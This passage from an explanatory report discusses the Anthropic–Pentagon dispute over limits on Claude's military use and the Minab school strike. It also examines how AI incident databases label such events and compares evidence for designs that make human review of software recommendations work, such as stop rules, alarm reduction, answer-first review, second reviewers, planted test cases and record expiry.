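A supplier can also try to limit how its customer uses a system. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, allowed most military uses but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

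Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The company offered to help with research to make autonomous systems more reliable. On surveillance, he said the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using Claude in either way and that existing law and policy set the limits. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. An officer cannot easily plan around software whose supplier might object during a war. Bondar and Mande argue on related grounds that the government should own the software that directs drones, partly to protect it from a chief executive's decisions.

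On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Each side has a strong point. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. But a supplier knows its model's failures better than most customers do, and the order to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days suggests that a customer can change its own policy without telling anyone.

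The dispute has little direct bearing on Minab because neither of Anthropic's exceptions covers a target list that people approve. A supplier could fully enforce both exceptions and the school could still be on the list. The company would also have trouble checking compliance on a classified network, where it may see little of what users do.

### What the public gets to read

How much outsiders learn depends on who investigates. The table compares several events from earlier sections.

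| Event | Investigator | Time until publication | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's order, 2022 | Two financial regulators | 2 years | Detailed notices, after a settlement |
| Marshall oil spill, 2010 | Independent safety agency | 2 years | Full report, with control-room data |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | US military | Under 2 months | Report with parts blacked out |
| F/A-18 shot down by Patriot, 2003 | Pentagon advisory board | Nearly 2 years | Short summary |
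| Minab school strike, 2026 | US military | Unpublished after almost 9 months | Accounts from unnamed officials |

The Flight 655 report shows that armed forces can quickly publish a detailed account of an event, even one that embarrasses them. They can remove legitimate secrets, such as how a radar classifies a missile. The age of a database record about a school seems much less sensitive, particularly after the school has been destroyed.

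The investigator's task also affects which causes the public hears about. Financial regulators look for breaches of their rules, so their notices focus on missing controls and slow repairs. Firms that settle can also influence the wording. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent the next accident and pays more attention to training, fatigue and procedures. American law bars NTSB reports from being used as evidence in suits for damages, which gives witnesses somewhat more reason to be candid.

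Unnamed officials choose what to disclose, and each may prefer to blame someone else. In the leaks about Minab, they cited the database, the commanders' haste and staff who trusted Maven too much. All of these explanations may be true, but a reader cannot tell what the officials left out.

American pipeline companies must report even fairly small oil spills and state on the regulator's form whether leak detection software helped reveal them. These reports are public, so researchers can count failures that no journalist noticed. Banks do not publish a similar list of crime alerts they wrongly dismissed, and armed forces do not publish one of targets they misidentified and corrected in time.

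### How incident databases label Minab

Databases of AI incidents collect press reports in an attempt to fill such gaps. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* covers the Minab strike. Its editors cautiously describe a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system that was "reportedly implicated", and mark the roles of Palantir, Anthropic and the military as "alleged".

The structured part of the entry is worded less cautiously. A program classified the event and entered "AI" as the main cause, with "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. By definition, the cause field records only which entity the reports present as the main cause, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries and counts that column could easily miss this.

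The entry is based on two newspaper reports. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list and may have been mistaken for a military site. The Guardian's report, headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", disputes that AI was to blame. Neither report found that software caused the strike.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news articles. On its page *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, the summary and reasoning are both labelled "AI generated". According to the reasoning, Maven "directly contributed" to the strike, and its role in speeding up targeting was central. The page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

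The monitor had only news articles. An article that mentions both Maven and the school can support a claim that the military used AI in the same campaign. To show that AI caused the strike on the school, an investigator would have to show that people working without the software would probably have found the error or left the school off the target list.

The databases can still help researchers find events and the first reports about them. Using them to count events is riskier because the two entries concern the same strike, and anyone who combined the databases without removing duplicates would count it twice.

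### Why the known cases give a distorted picture

People compiling a database limited to AI have little reason to include Marshall, because the software there used physical equations. They will include Minab, where the system is newer but almost nobody outside the military has seen the records. The cases labelled AI failures are therefore often the ones with the weakest evidence about what went wrong.

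Disclosure also affects which industry looks more error-prone. Suppose banks and armed forces each make 100 serious errors with decision-support software. If regulators publish 20 of the banks' errors and journalists uncover two of the military's, banks will appear to make ten times as many errors as armed forces.

Public cases can also overstate the share of failures that involve ignored warnings, which are prominent in the accounts of Citigroup, Knight Capital, Marshall, San Pedro Bay and Minab. An ignored warning usually leaves a timestamped record, which gives an investigator a clear story. A system that gives no warning leaves much less evidence. Suppose 100 failures divide equally between the two kinds, and investigators publish 20 of those with ignored warnings but only five of those with no warning. Ignored warnings would then feature in 80% of the public cases, but in only half of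 all the failures.

A silent failure can last a long time. Starling Bank took five and a half years to find a wrong setting in its sanctions screening. In many places, failures may never have set off an alarm, so a reader who knew only the famous cases might wrongly conclude that operators mostly need to pay more attention to alarms.

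## Which changes make human checking work better?

An organisation can change what operators see, how long they have, or what happens if they do nothing. Such changes can give an analyst more time or a pipeline controller a second meter, whereas telling them to pay more attention costs almost nothing but provides neither. The table compares nine such changes by the evidence for them.

| Change | Evidence | Main doubt |
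|---|---|---|
| Limits that operators cannot dismiss | Reconstruction of Citigroup's error | They catch only errors that software can measure |
| Stop rules | Two oil spills in which crews kept restarting the pumps | Staff may find a way around them |
| Fewer, ranked alarms | Before-and-after figures from a chemical plant | Fewer alarms may not mean fewer accidents |
| The operator answers first | Controlled experiments | The results conflict |
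| A second, independent reviewer | Recorded decisions from ten datasets | It was not a workplace trial |
| Limits on caseload | Arithmetic and accounts of rushed reviews | Extra time is little use without evidence to examine |
| Planted test cases | An experiment with radiologists | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |
| Expiry dates on data | The Minab strike, mostly from unnamed officials | Staff may renew a date without checking |
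| Approval and logging of changes | Enforcement cases at Knight Capital and Two Sigma | Each change may look harmless on its own |

### Hard blocks and stop rules

A hard block suits entries that software can measure and that are almost always mistakes, such as Citigroup's US$444 billion order. It also stops some legitimate work, so someone needs the authority to raise the limit, and under pressure that person may raise it whenever anyone asks. This is less likely if they gain nothing from the order, and the firm can count how often they raise the limit.

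A milder design locks out operators who keep ignoring the system's warnings. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to change Autosteer, which steers while the driver supervises. After the update, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to it. Kahn and colleagues report that it was unclear how well the changes worked, and the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

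A stop rule requires the pumps to stop, say, 10 minutes after an alarm unless someone has established its cause. Enbridge had such a rule before the Marshall spill, but staff used a draft procedure that gave them more time. It would be safer for software to track the time and for the company to define in advance what counts as establishing the cause. "Probably column separation" would not count, but a reading from a separate meter might. The rule also has to cover restarts, or a crew can stop the pumps after every alarm and start them again, as happened in San Pedro Bay.

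Stopping can be worthwhile even if nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a stop costs $50,000 and stopping a real leak early saves $20 million. Then

50,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.25%

so the rule pays for itself if more than one alarm in 400 is correct. A controller who has seen hundreds of harmless alarms may still find the rule absurd, and each restart disturbs the readings that the leak detection uses. A company with a stop rule therefore also needs to reduce its false alarms, or staff will look for ways to avoid it.

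### Fewer and better-ranked alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have two main references on alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999; the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation first published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The table combines figures from two suppliers of control systems, ABB and Emerson (*Alarm management by numbers*).

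| Measure | Suggested level for one operator |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | Less than 1 alarm every 10 minutes |
| Highest manageable rate over the long term | 12 alarms an hour |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms |
| Priorities | About 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low |

Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives the example of a flood that starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

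According to Emerson, these levels rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They are a sensible starting point, but not a measured threshold at which operators begin to miss alarms. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and concluded that the average rate was achievable, though not every console met it. Alarms are often poorly ranked, too. In a university thesis, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the share the standard allows.

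*From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, describes an alarm review at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. Operators there had three to four pages of standing alarms, most of the plant's alarms were "critical" by default, and staff had left the alarm horn off because of constant nuisance alarms. Over six months, a team of operators, engineers and maintenance staff reviewed about 9,000 alarms. They asked whether each one signalled something unexpected that required action, and recorded its likely cause, the right response and the time allowed. The alarm load fell by 84%, leaving 10 to 12 alarms active at a time, and staff turned the horn back on.

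Scofield and colleagues worked for the plant's owner, and they give no figures for missed alarms, response times or accidents. The team also cannot have reviewed every alarm equally thoroughly. It met twice a month for at most 5.5 hours, which comes to no more than 66 hours in total, or about 26 seconds per alarm. The team must have handled many similar alarms together or done much of the work between meetings.

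One of the plant's techniques was to turn some alarms on only when they could indicate a problem. For example, a low-pressure alarm on a pump's outlet can stay silent while the pump is off. This removes a common nuisance, but it can also hide a real problem. At Marshall, the leak alarm cleared because the line had shut down, and this reassured the controllers.

Operators can still doubt alarms when the alarm rate meets the target. The crew in San Pedro Bay got eight leak alarms in about 13 hours, well within every limit in the table. They needed a quick way to check whether an alarm was correct.

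### Asking for the operator's answer first

Operators who have to answer before seeing the system's recommendation can compare it with their own answer, while those who see it first may check only whether it looks reasonable. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this design and two similar ones, one in which people had to click to see the advice and another in which they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

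| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once, with an explanation | Click, wait or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Delaying the advice more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, participants answered correctly about 67% of the time with delayed advice and 72% with immediate advice. Participants also found the delayed designs more complex. The more participants trusted or liked a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between designs.

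Newer tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. A fourth group answered neither kind of question.

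Ghosh and colleagues found significantly less overreliance with the questions about assumptions than with the "what if" questions. No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the improvement over asking nothing, though the researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. In a model that adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

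*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that would not write text until the user had stated a position and a supporting claim. After writing an essay, the 398 participants checked eight passages without AI. Those who had used the delayed chatbot were not significantly more accurate than those who had used an ordinary one. They finished checking almost five minutes sooner, but had spent almost five minutes longer writing. They reported more effort but did not find the design more disruptive. Across all groups, participants noticed only about half of the flawed passages.

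Trials with physicians come closer to professional work. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% without AI and 82% after seeing its opinion. The difference between the groups' final scores could be chance. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so having to answer first did not put physicians off using it.

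The design also had a flaw in that physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it. Sending the AI only the case would prevent this.

The results probably depend on the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier findings that users skim when there is too little friction and feel burdened when there is too much.

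An organisation might still ask for the operator's answer before showing the AI's advice, because it can then count how often the advice corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, this comparison showed that AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. The method suits loans and target lists better than leak alarms, since a pipeline controller has no particular reason to judge a section of pipe until the alarm sounds.

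### A second reviewer with different data

Organisations can also have a person and an AI judge each case independently, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this by combining recorded decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

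The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it. The independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while people who received the AI's advice adopted it in only 34%. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice.

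By these figures, the arrangement accepts about 78 more of the AI's right answers and about 43 more of its wrong ones per 1,000 cases. This is a net benefit if all errors are equally bad, but for a target list it does net harm if striking a wrong target is more than about 1.8 times as bad as sparing a legitimate one. A commander could apply a stricter rule, striking only when the person and the AI agree. At the same rates, this would stop about 130 of 230 wrong recommendations, but also about 210 of 770 correct ones.

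The other 100 wrong recommendations would get through because the person and the AI made the same mistake. A second person looking at the same evidence may well make it too, so a separate source, such as a newer satellite image or another flow meter, can be worth the extra cost.

The second reviewer also needs to be good at the task. In three comparisons, the arrangement did worse than giving people the AI's advice with an explanation. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could barely tell from real ones.

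### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, and each needs 15 minutes of review.

1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours

250 ÷ 8 = 31.25

The organisation therefore needs about 31 people on eight-hour shifts, or about 38 if breaks and handovers leave each person 6.5 hours for reviewing. Reviewing one case in three a second time adds about 83 hours of work, or ten more people. At this pace, one person can review 32 cases in a shift, so Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist could have covered about 3% of the first day's targets in Iran.

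A limit of 32 cases per shift would force managers to hire more reviewers or act on fewer recommendations. Managers could also sort the cases. If 200 difficult cases get 30 minutes each and the other 800 get five, the total review time falls to 167 hours, or about 21 people. However, sorting also requires judgment. At Minab, analysts gave fixed sites, including the school, a low priority.

Managers can get around a limit by making the system flag less, as TD Bank did when it refused changes that would add false alerts. To guard against this, someone outside the team could regularly review a random sample of what the system did not flag. The organisation also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody has reviewed, and for a strike the safe default is not to attack.

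### Planted test cases

Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if they still miss the errors. An organisation can measure how many they miss by slipping cases with known answers into their normal work. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Planted errors can expose weaknesses in human checking, as they did in the mammogram experiment from the first section. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to make it seem credible, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. These figures don't show that testing staff this way makes them better at the job.

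Reviewers also need planted cases where the system is right, or someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If each of 31 reviewers saw one planted error per shift, the team would reach the 100 or so errors needed for a useful estimate in just over three days. A single reviewer would need 100 shifts. At 15 minutes each, the planted errors would take up about 3% of the team's time.

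Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them gives misleading results if the errors are too obvious or all of one type. In a targeting system it is also dangerous, because a fake target must never reach the real strike list. Unannounced leak tests on a pipeline avoid the risk of fake data because oil actually leaves the line.

### Expiry dates and change records

Reviewers would have fewer errors to catch if old records dropped out of use automatically. A target record could expire a set time after its last check and return to the list only after an analyst had compared it with new evidence. This would prevent senior officers from dismissing a warning about old data, which CNN's sources said happened before the Minab strike.

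The period before a record expires should depend on how soon the information is likely to change. A missile launcher's position might expire within hours, and a building's description after a year. If a military keeps 10,000 building records and each check takes 30 minutes, annual checks need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Doing all the checks in the week before a war would take 125 people working 40 hours each.

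An analyst under pressure might renew a record without checking it. The software can make this harder by requiring evidence dated after the last check. A function like the one Palantir later added to Maven might help choose which records to check first, but an expired record should stay blocked even if the software finds nothing wrong with it.

Changes to the software need checks too. Two were suggested earlier for Two Sigma: a second person's approval and a regular comparison with the approved version. These could also have revealed the old code on Knight Capital's eighth server. A log should record who made each change and why. Reviewing each of the roughly 300 updates on the Transocean Enabler for two hours would have taken about 600 hours.

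Reviewers who approve changes one at a time can miss the combined effect, so engineers can also rerun a fixed set of cases, including past failures, after each change.

### When delay does harm

A hard block or a long review can also kill people. A compulsory 15-minute review would have left the Patriot crew in Kuwait defenceless against a real missile. Aircraft makers have long faced a similar choice. Airbus's flight controls normally keep pilots within set limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that each approach has its own risks.

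However, limits can vary from decision to decision, depending on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much harm waiting would do.

| Decision | If the action is wrong | If the operator waits | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a pipeline | Hours of lost flow | A growing spill | Automatic stop |
| Send an enormous order | Losses the firm cannot undo | Usually little harm | Hard block |
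| Strike a building listed in an old record | Deaths | Usually little harm | Hard block until a new check |
| Fire at a suspected incoming missile | Deaths | Possibly the crew's own deaths | Quick decision, with better information prepared in advance |

The rule is harder to apply in some cases, such as when soldiers come under fire from a building whose record has expired and could be killed while waiting for a full review. Their report of the gunfire is new evidence about how the building is being used, so the rule could accept it as the required check. The commander would still have to consider any civilians inside.

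Commanders also have a reason to call everything urgent. At Minab, the hurry came from the plan for a massive opening attack, not from any known threat at the school. An emergency exception could require the officer to name the immediate threat, and someone outside the command could review every use afterwards. If officers had used it for 600 of 1,000 targets, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that all were emergencies.
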